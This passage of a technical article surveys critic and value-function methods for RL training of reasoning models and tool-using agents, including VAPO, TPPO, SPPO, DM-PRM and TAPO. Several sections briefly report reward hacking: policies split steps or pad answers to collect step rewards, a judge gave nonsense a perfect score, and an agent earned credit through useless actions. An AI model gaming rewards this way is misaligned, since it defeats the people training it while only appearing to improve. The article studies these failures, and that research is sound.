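*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) kept an ordinary critic but set both λ and γ to 1, training with plain PPO and a simple rule-based reward. According to the survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), its model performed about as well as DeepSeek-R1-Zero after a tenth as many training steps. Step counts are a crude measure because steps can differ in size, but the result shows that PPO can work for long reasoning. It is little evidence that critics help assign credit, because at λ = 1 the critic is only a baseline.

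Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), another 2025 method that the survey covers, addresses two problems. First, a critic copied from a reward model has learned to score finished answers, not partial ones. Second, ordinary PPO uses the same λ to compute the policy's advantages and, if the trainer builds the critic's targets from the critic's own later estimates, to compute those targets. At λ = 0.95, an early token's target then contains almost nothing of the real result, so errors near the end must propagate back through thousands of tokens. VC-PPO addresses this second problem with decoupled GAE, which allows a different λ for each calculation.

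*VAPO* (2025) builds on this. Its critic learns from the final results, with λ = 1, while the policy's λ depends on the length l of the solution:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl), with α = 0.05

VAPO sets λ to 0.98 for a 1,000-token solution and 0.998 for a 10,000-token one. The average lookahead in an advantage estimate is therefore about 5% of the solution's length, compared with 20 tokens at λ = 0.95. VAPO still depends heavily on the critic, since only about two billionths of the final reward reaches the first token directly.

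In the VAPO paper's tests on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, plain PPO with λ = 0.95 scored 5, while the model DeepSeek trained without a critic scored 47. VAPO scored 33 without decoupled GAE and 45 without the length-dependent λ, so the critic's targets mattered much more than the policy's exact λ. Wei and colleagues count VAPO among the methods that reported strong results against GRPO, but note that these comparisons typically use a single batch size.

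### Changing what the critic predicts

*Start Classifying* (2026) faults the squared-error loss used to train critics. In its experiments, the usual critic overestimated the chance of success for solutions that were likely to fail. On AIME 2024 problems, this overestimation gave wrong solutions an average advantage of −0.60 and correct ones only +0.23.

The remedy, HL-Gauss PPO, trains the critic as a classifier. The critic assigns probabilities to 101 narrow ranges of value and learns to match a target that puts most of the weight on the observed result and spreads the rest over neighbouring ranges in a bell curve. The average of the critic's distribution serves as V(sₜ), and the rest of PPO stays the same. With this change, the average advantages became about −0.46 and +0.46.

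An accurate critic doesn't always produce this symmetry, which the paper treats as a good sign. If the estimates are right on average, the advantages must add up to zero. With a success rate of p, the average penalty for failure is then p/(1 − p) times the average credit for success. The two are equal only when half of the attempts succeed, and the older critic's ratio of 2.6 would be correct at a success rate of 72%. The Brier score, a squared-error measure for probability forecasts, is better evidence because it measures accuracy directly. It fell from 0.296 to 0.121 for partial solutions with a true chance of success below one half.

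With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HL-Gauss PPO averaged 18.7% over five mathematics competitions, compared with 15.9% for PPO and 16.0% for DAPO, a critic-free recipe. Pass@256 was 48.1% for HL-Gauss PPO, 38.5% for PPO and 42.3% for DAPO. HL-Gauss PPO beat PPO by 5.2 points on AIME 2025 but only 0.9 on AIME 2024. These runs used λ = 1, which had worked best in the paper's tests. At this setting, better value estimates could reduce the noise in the updates but couldn't change their average direction.

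TPPO addresses the critic's failure to follow the ups and downs within a solution. It uses a consequence of Bayes' rule. If success has probability V, its odds are V/(1 − V), and each new token multiplies these odds by a ratio:

odds(sₜ₊₁) = odds(sₜ) · p(aₜ | sₜ, success) / p(aₜ | sₜ, failure)

The ratio compares how likely the policy is to write this token in solutions that will succeed with how likely it is to write it in solutions that will fail. For example, a token that is twice as likely in solutions that will succeed raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.67, because the odds go from 1 to 2. If the next token is four times as likely in solutions that will fail, the odds fall to 0.5 and the chance to 0.33.

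Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions. TPPO's critic outputs an increment at every token, and the running total is its estimate of the log-odds of success. An ordinary critic computes each estimate separately. TPPO's critic learns the increments from final results alone, without step labels or extra completions.

Wang and colleagues compared several methods with eight solutions per problem. These are average accuracies on seven mathematics benchmarks:

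| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.4 | 38.5 |
| PPO | 34.6 | 37.5 |
| VAPO | 32.0 | 37.6 |
| SPPO | 35.6 | 38.0 |
| TPPO | 41.6 | 45.9 |

TPPO's accuracy is 6.2 and 7.4 points higher than GRPO's, a far larger gain than most step-reward methods achieved, but it isn't clear that better credit for single steps explains it. When the researchers froze the policy and trained different critics on it, TPPO's critic predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time, only slightly more often than an ordinary critic with the same loss function (50.7%). TPPO's advantages, computed with λ = 1, improved much more. At later checkpoints, their signs agreed with those from sampled values 15 to 20 points more often than PPO's did. Most of the benefit may therefore come from a better baseline.

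The size of the gain also warrants some caution, because the baselines may be weak. In a separate test on code, plain PPO lowered Qwen3.5-9B's LiveCodeBench score from 61.9% to 57.6%, which made it easy to beat, while TPPO raised the score to 73.1%. VAPO also did worse than plain PPO on the smaller model in the table, which is hard to reconcile with VAPO's own results. Other teams will have to reproduce TPPO's lead against carefully tuned baselines.

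### One estimate for the whole problem

*SPPO* (2026) gives up on values for partial text. It argues that asking a critic to break one final result into credit for thousands of tokens only produces noise. SPPO therefore treats the whole solution as a single action, and its critic reads only the problem and predicts how likely the policy is to solve it. Every token gets the same advantage,

A = R − V(problem)

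This is GRPO's comparison with a learned prediction in place of the group's average. In the table above, SPPO is within half a point of GRPO on both models. Its advantage is that it can learn from a single solution per problem, while GRPO needs several to compare. With one solution per problem on Qwen3-8B-Base, SPPO scored 37.3%, about the same as PPO's 37.4%, and TPPO scored 44.9%.

Trajectory Bellman residual minimization (TBRM), from Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, does without a separate critic altogether. It treats the scores that the policy computes for possible next tokens as estimates of future reward. Value-based methods normally require these estimates to be consistent from each token to the next, but TBRM imposes a single condition on the whole solution. When the token-by-token terms cancel, the loss for a solution y to a problem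 x is

(V(x) + log [p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] − R/β)²

Here p_ref is a fixed reference model, β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to it, and V(x) comes from the policy's own scores for the first token. The loss is zero when the logarithm equals R/β − V(x), so a solution that does better than expected should become more probable than it was under the reference model. As in SPPO, the method estimates a value only for the problem.

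Yuan and colleagues report that TBRM averaged 1.3 points more than GRPO across six mathematics benchmarks. Under comparable conditions, it outperformed PPO with 22.5% less training time and 33% less GPU memory.

### When a critic pays for itself

Most of these comparisons use only one batch size, and the choice of batch size can determine the result. A larger batch averages away noise but not systematic errors. A critic that reduces noise but introduces systematic errors should therefore help most with small batches. Wei and colleagues tested this in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models.

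They describe a method by two numbers. Its alignment c is the cosine of the angle between its average update and the true best direction, so c = 1 means no systematic error in direction. Its noise scale ν measures how much single updates scatter. With B solutions per batch, the expected cosine is roughly

c / √(1 + ν/B)

Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. At B = 100, PPO's updates point in a better direction, with a cosine of 0.57 compared with 0.30 for GRPO. The cosines are equal at B = 1,500, and at B = 10,000 GRPO's is higher, at 0.95 compared with 0.80 for PPO.

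The training runs broadly followed this pattern. On mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-3B, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batches of 4 and 16 solutions. At batches of 1,024 and 4,096, GRPO tied with or beat every version of PPO. The version that relied most on its critic fell behind, though it still relied on its critic less than VAPO does.

The second language-model test used much longer tasks, in which Qwen3.5-4B worked in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns. PPO scored up to 5.9 points higher than GRPO at batch sizes of 128 and 512, and the two were level at 2,048. PPO at a batch size of 128 matched GRPO's score at 512 with about a quarter of the computation (91 GPU-hours against 342). At 2,048, GRPO reached the same score as PPO with 18% to 29% less computation. Each terminal result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points could be partly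 chance.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from 512 solutions per update, many of them very long, so the tie at large batches doesn't show whether a good critic would have helped it.

Wei and colleagues also tried PPO with λ = 1 in simulated control tasks. It did almost exactly as well as the version that relied only lightly on its critic. In those tasks, at least, the critic helped mostly by providing a better baseline at each point, and hardly at all by judging single actions from the value estimates that followed them.

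### What carries over from games

Reasoning text meets several of the conditions that made values learnable in Go. The next state is predictable, the result is clear, and the trainer can return to any point and continue from there. VinePPO depends on such resets, which most reinforcement learning environments don't allow.

Other conditions that hold in Go don't hold for reasoning text. Text lacks the recurring patterns of a small board, and changing one digit can make a sound argument wrong. Every Go game starts from the same empty board, whereas each mathematics problem has its own chance of success, so a critic for text can reduce its error a great deal just by recognising easy problems.

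Mistakes also last longer in Go, because a player can't take a move back and a strong opponent punishes blunders. A reasoning model has no opponent and can abandon a bad line of reasoning. Its chance of success after a mistake depends on how well the policy detects the mistake, which keeps changing during training. AlphaZero's value network also had to follow a changing policy, but it had far more data to learn from.

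PPO's critic learns from every token of each solution, and all the tokens in a solution have the same label. The same kind of training data led AlphaGo's first value network to memorise games. AlphaGo's designers were able to switch to 30 million positions, each from a separate game. In the VinePPO experiments on MATH, the critic had only 736,000 separate results to learn from, based on 64 solutions to each of 11,500 problems.

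At λ = 1, PPO's critic serves only as a baseline. AlphaGo's value network helped only modestly in that role, so modest gains from PPO's critic are unsurprising. To be as useful as AlphaGo's network was in search, a critic for text would have to rank alternative next steps, and PPO's critic ranked them with close to chance accuracy.

Reasoning tasks have one advantage over Go because the trainer often knows the answer in advance. Wei and colleagues gave a reference solution or the hidden tests to their critics but not to the policy. Using such a critic as a baseline doesn't bias the policy's updates, provided that the extra information is independent of the policy's next token given the text so far. The critic can check whether a partial solution is heading towards the known answer, which should be easier than predicting the result from the text alone.

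## Why several reasoning-model projects dropped step-level rewards

DeepSeek trained R1 without step scores or a critic after trying more elaborate methods. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes two failures from early in the project, one with a process reward model and one with an AlphaGo-style tree search. DeepSeek's researchers add that these failures don't show that the methods can't produce good reasoning models.

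### DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts

DeepSeek gives three reasons for abandoning process reward models (PRMs). Individual steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because labels from another model may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, using a PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the model being trained raises its scores without reasoning any better. Retraining the PRM to counter this takes more computation and complicates the training system.

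The researchers still thought PRMs were good at ranking finished solutions and helping to guide a search, but in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit was too small to justify the extra computation. The account gives no scores, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

For the tree search, the researchers prompted the model to tag its reasoning steps so that the search could extend a solution one part at a time. A value model trained beforehand guided the search. The researchers then trained both the policy and the value model on the answers the search found and repeated the process, in a loop similar to AlphaGo Zero's.

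The loop of search and training stalled on text, which DeepSeek attributes to the number of possible continuations, far larger than in chess. DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could try at each point, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. If a search can try only four continuations and none contains the key idea, searching further along those four doesn't help. DeepSeek also found it hard to train a value model precise enough to guide every step. Search could still improve answers with a fixed, pre-trained value model, but it didn't make the language model better from one round to the next.

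The number of possible continuations can't be the whole explanation. Go has roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible games, but AlphaGo could search effectively because its policy network proposed a few sensible moves and its value network identified bad positions early. A pretrained language model also proposes sensible continuations, so the value model was probably the weak point.

### Separate decisions about steps and critics

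The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi k1.5 model (2025) without tree search, value functions or process reward models. It credits the model's results mainly to long solutions and a better method for updating the policy.

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI left out both step rewards and the critic, but a project can drop one and keep the other:

| Project | Step-level rewards | Critic |
|---|---|---|
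| DeepSeek-R1 | No | No |
| Kimi k1.5 | No | No |
| DAPO | No | No |
| Magistral | No | No |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | No | Yes, only as a baseline |
| VAPO | No | Yes |
| VPPO | Yes | No |
| Gao and colleagues' experiments | Yes | Yes |

A "no" in this table may mean that a project tried step rewards and gave them up, as DeepSeek did, or that it left them out from the start. Mistral's published reasons for Magistral's reward, for example, concern the share of tests passed, not the scoring of reasoning steps.

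### Principle, cost or engineering

A reason of principle would still hold if computation were free and the software worked perfectly. Most of DeepSeek's reasons don't meet that standard.

The difficulty of defining a step is largely an engineering problem, and it affects only methods that need steps. PRIME and an ordinary critic both assign a number to every token instead. Step boundaries become a weakness when the policy can choose them. In the VPPO experiments, for example, the model split long steps to collect more reward.

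The one objection in principle to judging steps is that some, such as "Let's try coordinates", are neither true nor false. A grader can still score such a step by the policy's chance of success from that point, even if that chance is hard to estimate. The rest of the objection is about the cost and quality of labels, and it has weakened since DeepSeek's work because general reasoning models have become better at finding errors. Even o1-mini, without special training, beat the Qwen team's best PRM on ProcessBench.

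The evidence doesn't establish that a policy will "inevitably" exploit a learned judge. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, training collapsed when the trainer added up positive step scores, but not when it used Clip and Delta. PRIME keeps retraining its judge on the checker's verdicts, which requires no new labels. Those runs were short, though, and a policy has more chances to find a judge's mistakes over 10,000 updates than over a few hundred. Repeatedly running and retraining a judge for a model with 671 billion parameters would also be expensive, so DeepSeek's third reason is mostly about cost.

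Besides the compute and difficulty involved in training a critic, DeepSeek objected to how PPO handles the penalty that trainers often apply when a policy drifts from a reference model. PPO usually subtracts this penalty from the reward at every token. If it averages 0.0001 per token, a 10,000-token solution loses a full point, as much as a right answer earns, which can stop solutions from growing longer. GRPO puts the penalty directly into the training loss, but a trainer could do the same while keeping a critic. DeepSeek's own training software supported PPO and could load a critic when needed, so whether to use one is also an engineering choice.

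Model size complicates these findings. In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning produced no meaningful improvement on AIME in models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, which became repetitive as their solutions grew longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters improved substantially. Most published experiments with step rewards use models of 9 billion parameters or fewer, so their results may not carry over to larger ones. However, a small model did improve in a later DeepSeek experiment. After about 10,000 updates, Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version.

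### A wrong turn that ends well

Moonshot AI's argument against value functions is closer to an objection in principle. If a model could continue a solution with either a correct step or a mistaken one, an exact value function would rate the mistaken step lower, so training would discourage it. But if the model then notices the mistake and reaches the right answer, Moonshot AI's researchers consider the whole attempt worth learning from because it demonstrates trial and error. Rewarding only the final answer reinforces the whole attempt, including the mistaken step.

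Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, regards the same effect as a flaw. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he complained that outcome rewards reinforce every wrong step in a solution that reaches the correct answer, and he called this noise.

The multiplication example shows where both are right. The chance of success was 0.90 before the false line and 0.70 after it. With 0.90 as the baseline, a solution that recovers earns the false line +0.10, while one that fails earns it −0.90. The average credit is

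0.7 × 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.90 = −0.20

This equals the change in value, 0.70 − 0.90. Karpathy is right that the reward from a single solution often reinforces the error, and it takes about 21 attempts containing the false line for the average to be two standard errors below zero. But averaged over enough attempts, outcome rewards discourage the error as much as an exact value function would, so they don't preserve wrong turns for practice.

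An exact value function would also teach recovery more directly than outcome rewards do. In the example, checking the work raises the solver's chance of success from 0.70 to 0.97, so the check earns +0.27, while the error earns −0.20. Outcome rewards give both steps the same credit in any one solution. Moonshot AI's argument is therefore not a good reason to reject accurate value functions, although real critics' estimates often fail to reflect either the error or the recovery.

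This objection is stronger against a PRM that scores validity, which gives a false line a low score even if the solver later corrects it. Under PURE's minimum rule, the false line also reduces the credit for every sound step before it. A policy trained this way could learn not to try uncertain ideas, even if it were good at abandoning the bad ones.

Karpathy was not recommending PRMs either. In the same interview, he said automatic partial credit is hard to get right because policies exploit language-model judges, and he described a judge that gave a perfect score to nonsense.

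### Whether outcomes take more data to learn from

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether outcome rewards are inherently harder to learn from. They start with a fixed collection of recorded attempts, each H steps long. One version of the data includes the true reward for every step, and the other only the total, R. From the totals, their method looks for a step-reward function r̂ that fits them as closely as possible:

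r̂ = argminᵣ Σ [r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R]²

It then fills in the missing step rewards and passes the data to any algorithm that needs them. With n recorded attempts, the error in estimating a policy's average reward is at most about

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|𝓡|/δ) / n)

Here |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the permitted probability that the bound fails. C measures how well the data cover what the new policy does. It is the largest ratio, over all positions and moves, of how often the new policy makes a move to how often the recorded policy makes it. Algorithms that see step rewards also need data in proportion to C, so learning from totals is harder by at most a factor that grows as a power of H. That factor can be large. The bound on n grows as H³, so ten times as many steps could require a thousand times as many attempts.

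It may seem impossible to recover step rewards from totals, because errors in different steps could cancel out. Shared positions prevent this. Suppose two openings, A and B, lead to the same position, which has two possible endings, C and D. The four complete games earn these totals:

| | Ending C | Ending D |
|---|---|---|
| Opening A | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Opening B | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Comparing the rows shows that opening A is worth 0.2 more than opening B, and comparing the columns shows that ending C is worth 0.3 more than ending D. If the data contained only A followed by C and B followed by D, the totals would differ by 0.5, and there would be no way to tell how much of that difference came from the openings and how much from the endings.

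Reasoning text resembles the second case. The position is everything written so far, so two different openings never lead to the same position. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing a related training method, that for language models that treat each token as a move, covering single moves means covering whole solutions. If a new policy makes each of 100 steps 1.1 times as likely as before, the complete solution becomes 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000, times as likely, and C is at least that large. The theorem still holds, but it no longer guarantees that a reasonable amount of data is enough.

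The theorem also assumes that the true step rewards are among the candidates, and that they add up to the quantity that training should maximise. If the checker's verdict is the only true reward, every earlier step has a true reward of zero and the two kinds of data are identical. A person who marks the first error in a solution adds information that the theorem leaves out, so the theorem can't show whether PRM labels are worth collecting.

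*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a later thesis, takes that information into account and reaches a different conclusion. It compares step labels with outcome labels for training a verifier on chains of n steps. Step labels teach the verifier about each step directly, but with outcome labels it must also work out which step went wrong. Training with outcome labels therefore takes about n/ln n times as many examples, or 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. An experiment with 20-step chains also gave 6.7, but the theory leaves out constant factors, so it can't predict such an exact figure. This gap doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues, who allow for one that grows as a power of the number of steps. The thesis recommends step labels only if it is possible to verify that a chain has no redundant steps.

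The first theorem assumes a fixed dataset, but reinforcement learning for language models collects new attempts as the policy changes. For this case, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, found an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes if some fixed distribution of data could cover every policy under consideration. They also constructed a two-step problem with d unknown quantities in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with d under outcome rewards, but only about as d² under step rewards. It is unknown how often real reasoning problems resemble this one.

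Jia and colleagues' second theorem is more useful for designing step rewards. It says that the advantage function of any policy μ can serve as the step reward without changing which policy is best. For text, where each move has a predictable result, this advantage is

A(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

where V is the chance of success if μ continues from that point. The changes in V are the bonuses of Ng, Harada and Russell, with V as the potential, and the method in *Rewarding Progress* uses the same kind of step reward. Using the chance of success itself as the reward can make a worse policy come out on top. This fits the experiments in which adding up PRM scores encouraged padding.

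### Predictions that value functions will return

In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said he expected value functions to become useful again, if they weren't already in use. He described a model that pursues one approach for a thousand steps before concluding that it won't work. With a value function, training could use that conclusion to discourage the choice that led there, without waiting for a final answer. Patel raised DeepSeek's objection that the value of a partial solution is hard to learn. Sutskever replied that it might be difficult but that deep learning could do it.

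His example is one of the easier cases, because the model has already written that its approach failed and a critic only needs to recognise that statement. Mistakes that the model hasn't identified are harder to catch, like the false claim about sin²x = 0 that a critic mistook for progress.

Sutskever offered a prediction, not an experimental result. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has disclosed little beyond raising $3 billion, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). The published evidence for his view comes from the critic models discussed earlier, especially those that helped with small batches and long terminal tasks.

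### When each step is a tool call

Terminal tasks are among a growing number in which a model acts as an agent. It calls a tool, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, reads the result and decides what to do next. Each call and its result make up one turn. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, these tasks often take 10 to more than 100 turns and produce 100,000 to a million tokens, but the reward usually arrives only at the end. GRPO would apply the same advantage to every token in an attempt.

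Tool calls weaken several objections to step-level credit. The software records each call, so the trainer doesn't have to guess where a step begins. The result often shows whether the call did anything. Different attempts can also reach the same web page or the same room in a simulated house, which provides the shared positions that ordinary reasoning text lacks. Some actions, such as buying the wrong product, are also as hard to undo as a move in Go.

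A method called GiGPO already makes use of shared positions. It compares the results of attempts that passed through the same state and uses the comparison to give each action its own credit. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, use a judge instead. Their method, DM-PRM, asks a commercial model one question about each turn: did it make progress toward completing the task? The model answers with a probability p, and the trainer adds a credit to the usual advantage:

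credit = w · (p − μ)/σ

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the probabilities in the group, and w sets the weight of the credit. The trainer keeps σ at or above 0.1. Suppose one attempt in eight succeeds, so every turn in a failed attempt has a GRPO advantage of −0.38. If a turn in a failed attempt has p = 0.9, in a group where μ = 0.4 and σ = 0.25, it gets a credit of +2.0 when w = 1. Its total advantage is +1.62, so training still reinforces that action even though the attempt failed.

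Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and on purchases in WebShop, a simulated online shop. In the first round of training, all eight attempts failed on 9 of 16 ALFWorld tasks and 14 of 16 WebShop tasks. These are the success rates after 150 updates:

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
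| GRPO | 66.3 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0 | 92.9 | 72.2 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 | 86.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3 | 93.5 | 69.6 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 | 88.3 | 73.8 |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0 | 93.6 | 75.9 |

DM-PRM's gains over GRPO are far larger than those from step rewards in mathematics. But GiGPO, which has no judge, gains 20.0 points over GRPO in familiar rooms, compared with DM-PRM's 23.7, and 7.0 points on WebShop, compared with 13.1. Much of the benefit therefore comes from giving each turn its own credit, whatever the source. Adding DM-PRM to GiGPO or GraphGPO, another method that uses recurring states, brings smaller gains of 2 to 7 points, but on tasks that involve two objects it lowered GiGPO's success in familiar rooms from 81.1% to 67.8%.

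Judging the turns took less than 2% of the training time and cost under $20 per run, so cost was not an obstacle at this size. Reward hacking remained a concern. When the researchers replaced the judge with a hand-written rule, the agent learned to earn credit through actions that didn't help complete the task.

The judge's scores could also push the agent the wrong way even if it didn't exploit them. An untrained WebShop agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases get low scores, while searches get high ones. Comparing every action with the group's mean would therefore teach the agent to browse more and buy less. The researchers noticed this before training, so they compared purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches. They also point out that DM-PRM's credits can change which policy training arrives at, unlike bonuses that cancel out.

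Dong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TAPO*, get credit for tool calls without a judge. They trained agents to answer questions about images by searching the web and zooming in on parts of a picture. If a failed attempt contains a call similar to one in a successful attempt at the same question, their method reduces the penalty for that call:

new advantage = min(A + β · similarity · coverage · A₊, 0)

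A is the failed attempt's advantage, A₊ is the average advantage of the successful attempts with a matching call, and coverage is the share of successful attempts that contain such a call. β sets the strength of the correction. The cap at zero prevents any call in a failed attempt from earning positive credit.

At a moderate similarity threshold, more than half of the tool calls in failed attempts had such a match. When Dong and colleagues added the correction to SAPO, a relative of GRPO, the average score of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct over seven benchmarks rose from 62.48 to 65.21. The extra calculations took 0.06% of the training time.

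Dong and colleagues are only partly right to describe the original penalties as a bias in GRPO. Suppose all eight attempts make the same search and two succeed. The search receives +1.73 in each success and −0.58 in each failure, which adds up to zero across the eight attempts, as it should for an action that made no difference. With β = 0.3, TAPO shrinks each penalty to −0.06, and the total becomes about +3.1. The policy then becomes more likely to make the search, even though the search doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures. This may help by preserving useful kinds of search while the model is still learning to interpret the results. But besides removing noise, TAPO favours any call that appears in successful attempts.

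Other researchers are combining credit for whole turns with credit for parts of each turn. *VETTA* (2026), for example, uses value estimates to coordinate credit for turns and individual tokens.

DM-PRM and TAPO used models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and neither experiment shows whether the gains would last in a much larger model trained for longer. Closed laboratories are the most likely to know, but they leave most of their reward designs unpublished. OpenAI did state in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that it keeps automated graders from seeing the model's chain of thought during training.
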